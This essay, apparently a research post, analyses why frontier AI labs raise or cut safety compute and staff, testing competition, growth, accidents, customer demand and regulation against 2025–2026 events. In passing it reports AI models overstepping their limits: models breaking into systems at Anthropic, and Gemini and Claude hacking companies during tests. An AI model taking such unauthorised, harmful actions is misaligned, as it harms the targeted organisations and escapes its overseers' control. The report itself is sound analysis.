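Jones notes, for comparison, that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to fight Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year. Anthropic's safety compute, at an estimated $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion a year, is at most about half a per cent of that. Jones's figure covers everyone's spending, and the field may not be able to use that much money well, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic should spend hundreds of billions. But the gap is large enough that the labs' own incentives seem unlikely to close it.

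A lab that wants more compute for safety also has to take it from another use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compared taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If it comes from customers, they lose service immediately. If it comes from capabilities research, better models arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time but also delays the point at which research no longer needs its chips and they can go to customers.

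In the baseline, capabilities research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. With that split, the compute for a modest increase in safety work should come from customers' share, provided customers could use the chips that research later frees. Once research's share exceeds about 64%, the compute should come from research instead. Anthropic's share filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow research to make room for extra safety work. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of Claude, so research's share could be below 64%.

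Gan's results also suggest that a lab's safety share can fall without neglect. The best plan that customers pay for puts more than a third of compute into safety at the start and lowers the share to 5% by the halfway point, because knowledge gained early protects against all the later danger. This plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, while a constant share that costs customers the same reduces it to 58%. However, a lab following the plan would start far above the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported.

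### Five accounts and what they predict

| Account | Why safety effort would change | What we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Competition crowds safety out | Delays lose customers to rivals | Shorter tests when launches are close together |
| Growth dilutes safety | Sales and product teams grow faster | More safety staff but a lower share, mostly in years of fast hiring |
| Demonstrated danger raises effort | Accidents and alarming tests change managers' minds | Little change, then a jump some weeks or months after a shock |
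| Product safety displaces long-term research | Customers pay for reliable models | More filters and monitoring, fewer researchers on future systems |
| Law and outside pressure set a floor | Penalties and bad publicity make neglect costly | Labs become alike where rules apply and stay different elsewhere |

These accounts can all be true at once. The most common is competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less careful rivals. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that competition can also make firms wait, because a late entrant can learn from its rivals' mistakes.

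### Launches close to a rival's

Spring 2025 fits the competition account well. In under three weeks, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, Meta released Llama 4 with a thin one, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with none. OpenAI then released o3 after giving some testers less than a week with it. In the same month, it added the exception for rivals' behaviour to its safety framework.

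In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and two days before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. This fits badly with the account that labs cut safety whenever rivals are close, because such a lab should have released the model. Any commercial reason to hold it back would have applied just as much in a month with fewer rival releases.

Launch dates are a weak test of whether competition leads labs to rush, because labs release models so often. If each of five labs launched a model every 12 weeks, at random times, roughly three-quarters of launches would fall within two weeks of a rival's by chance. Most rushed tests would therefore look like a response to competition. A fair test would compare how often rushed and careful launches fall close to a rival's, but too few launches have known testing times to do that.

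### Years of fast hiring

Anthropic fits the dilution account best. It has hired very fast, with sales making up a growing part of its openings, and the share of its staff working on safety has very probably fallen since 2022. But the available counts don't show when the share fell, so we can't check whether it fell fastest when hiring was fastest.

Dilution can't explain the fall in OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024. Growth can lower safety staff's share of a company, but by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate the number of these staff nearly halved while OpenAI grew.

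Dilution also describes a result without explaining why a lab chose not to hire safety staff in proportion to its growth. The lab may have good reasons. Writing a safety framework takes about as much work at a company of 5,000 as at one of 500, so a growing lab can reasonably devote a smaller share of its resources to it. But every extra training run requires more monitoring.

Compute may offer a better test. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can't do indefinitely. If growth alone is diluting safety, safety's share of the labs' compute should stop falling when their growth slows, and a continued fall would mean that managers are choosing to let it happen.

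### Before and after July 2026

The clearest change in safety effort came in the months around the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced a training pause four weeks after it acknowledged the attack, paused again in September, and moved 5–10% of its compute to safety. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models nine days after OpenAI's acknowledgement and paused its riskier training. The most notable change to a written rule earlier in the year had weakened a safety commitment, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not.

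The sequence strongly suggests that the accidents mattered, but it doesn't show how much. In early August, OpenAI also concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Both companies were preparing to sell shares, politicians were paying attention, and an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures had called for tools to slow AI development. Any of these could have contributed to the response.

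Some of the timing also contradicts a simple account in which accidents drive safety effort. Anthropic held back Mythos months before the attack. Its six-week training delay came in November, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Counting worrying test results as demonstrated danger would let the account explain Mythos, but it would also make the account very hard to disprove.

Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which restraint means the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing, may also explain the November delay. Anthropic had the top model on Epoch's index when it announced its delay, and Google kept releasing Gemini models. These events fit the pattern, but Anthropic's lead was small and one delay isn't enough to confirm their model.

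### Which kinds of safety work grew?

If customers drive safety spending, labs should favour work that customers notice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses bear costs when the AI they use behaves badly. A provider can therefore charge more for a safer model, and competition among those businesses generally raises the provider's safety investment. Customers have much less reason to pay for research on systems that don't exist yet.

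OpenAI's record from 2024 to 2026 mostly fits this account. It closed its Superalignment team and later accepted higher training costs to monitor its models. The one-week tests of GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities don't contradict the account, because few customers would notice a missed biological weapons risk. But OpenAI hasn't published how it divides safety compute between current and future models, so we can't tell whether long-term research has recovered. Anthropic fits less well, since its November staff moves included alignment as well as security and safeguards.

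Since the European and Californian rules took effect, long delays in publishing safety reports have become hard to find, and even xAI now publishes reports. No comparable law requires labs to employ a certain number of safety researchers, and labs still differ widely on staffing. We would expect this if law sets a minimum level of safety effort. But publishing a report is also much cheaper than hiring a team, so labs might have converged on publishing reports without a law.

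A floor also covers only what the law requires. Anthropic supported the state transparency laws but argues in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency is no longer enough. Gan makes a similar point about the voluntary White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In his model, the accord therefore leaves each lab with the same reason to race.

### Labs that face the same competition

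Anthropic and xAI compete with the same companies, but Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic and xAI reportedly has two or three. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May 2026, much as Claude had done, but there is no record of a pause at Google. Neither shared competition nor danger alone can explain differences like these.

Small differences in what managers believe could explain large differences in safety share. In the invented model, a lab that chose a 4% share would need to think a disaster only about 35% worse, relative to the prize, than a lab that chose 1%. Those are roughly the estimated shares of staff working on safety at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, respectively. The 35% figure depends on the invented formula, but a fourfold gap in safety share needn't imply a fourfold gap in concern.

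A lab's position in the race may matter too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. That would fit xAI and Meta, which have weaker safety records than the leading labs. It doesn't fit Anthropic, which probably devoted its largest share of resources to safety in its early years, when it was small and behind OpenAI. Players in a game also risk much less than a company does.

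Founders and governance are the most likely remaining explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they built an outside trust into the company's structure. But people who care about safety may join Anthropic because of its reputation, so its culture could be both a cause and a result of its safety spending.

### What the data cannot separate

There are five accounts to test, but there is much public evidence on only three labs. Adding more launches or months helps less than the larger number of observations suggests, because events at the same lab aren't independent. For example, one executive's decision can shape a dozen releases.

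Changing definitions make this worse, because the staff counts and compute figures each measure different things at different dates. A trend line fitted to them would mostly reflect the changes in method.

Several causes also coincided in the summer of 2026. A developer outside this group, such as Xiaomi or DeepSeek, would be a useful comparison only if its safety spending were public.

Better evidence would come from a shock that hits some labs and not others. If one lab had a serious accident and its rivals raised safety compute as much as it did, shared danger or outside pressure would be a more likely explanation than lessons from the lab's own failure. A law with a size threshold would allow a similar comparison between models just above and just below it. Both tests need monthly figures for each kind of safety work, starting before the accident or the law.
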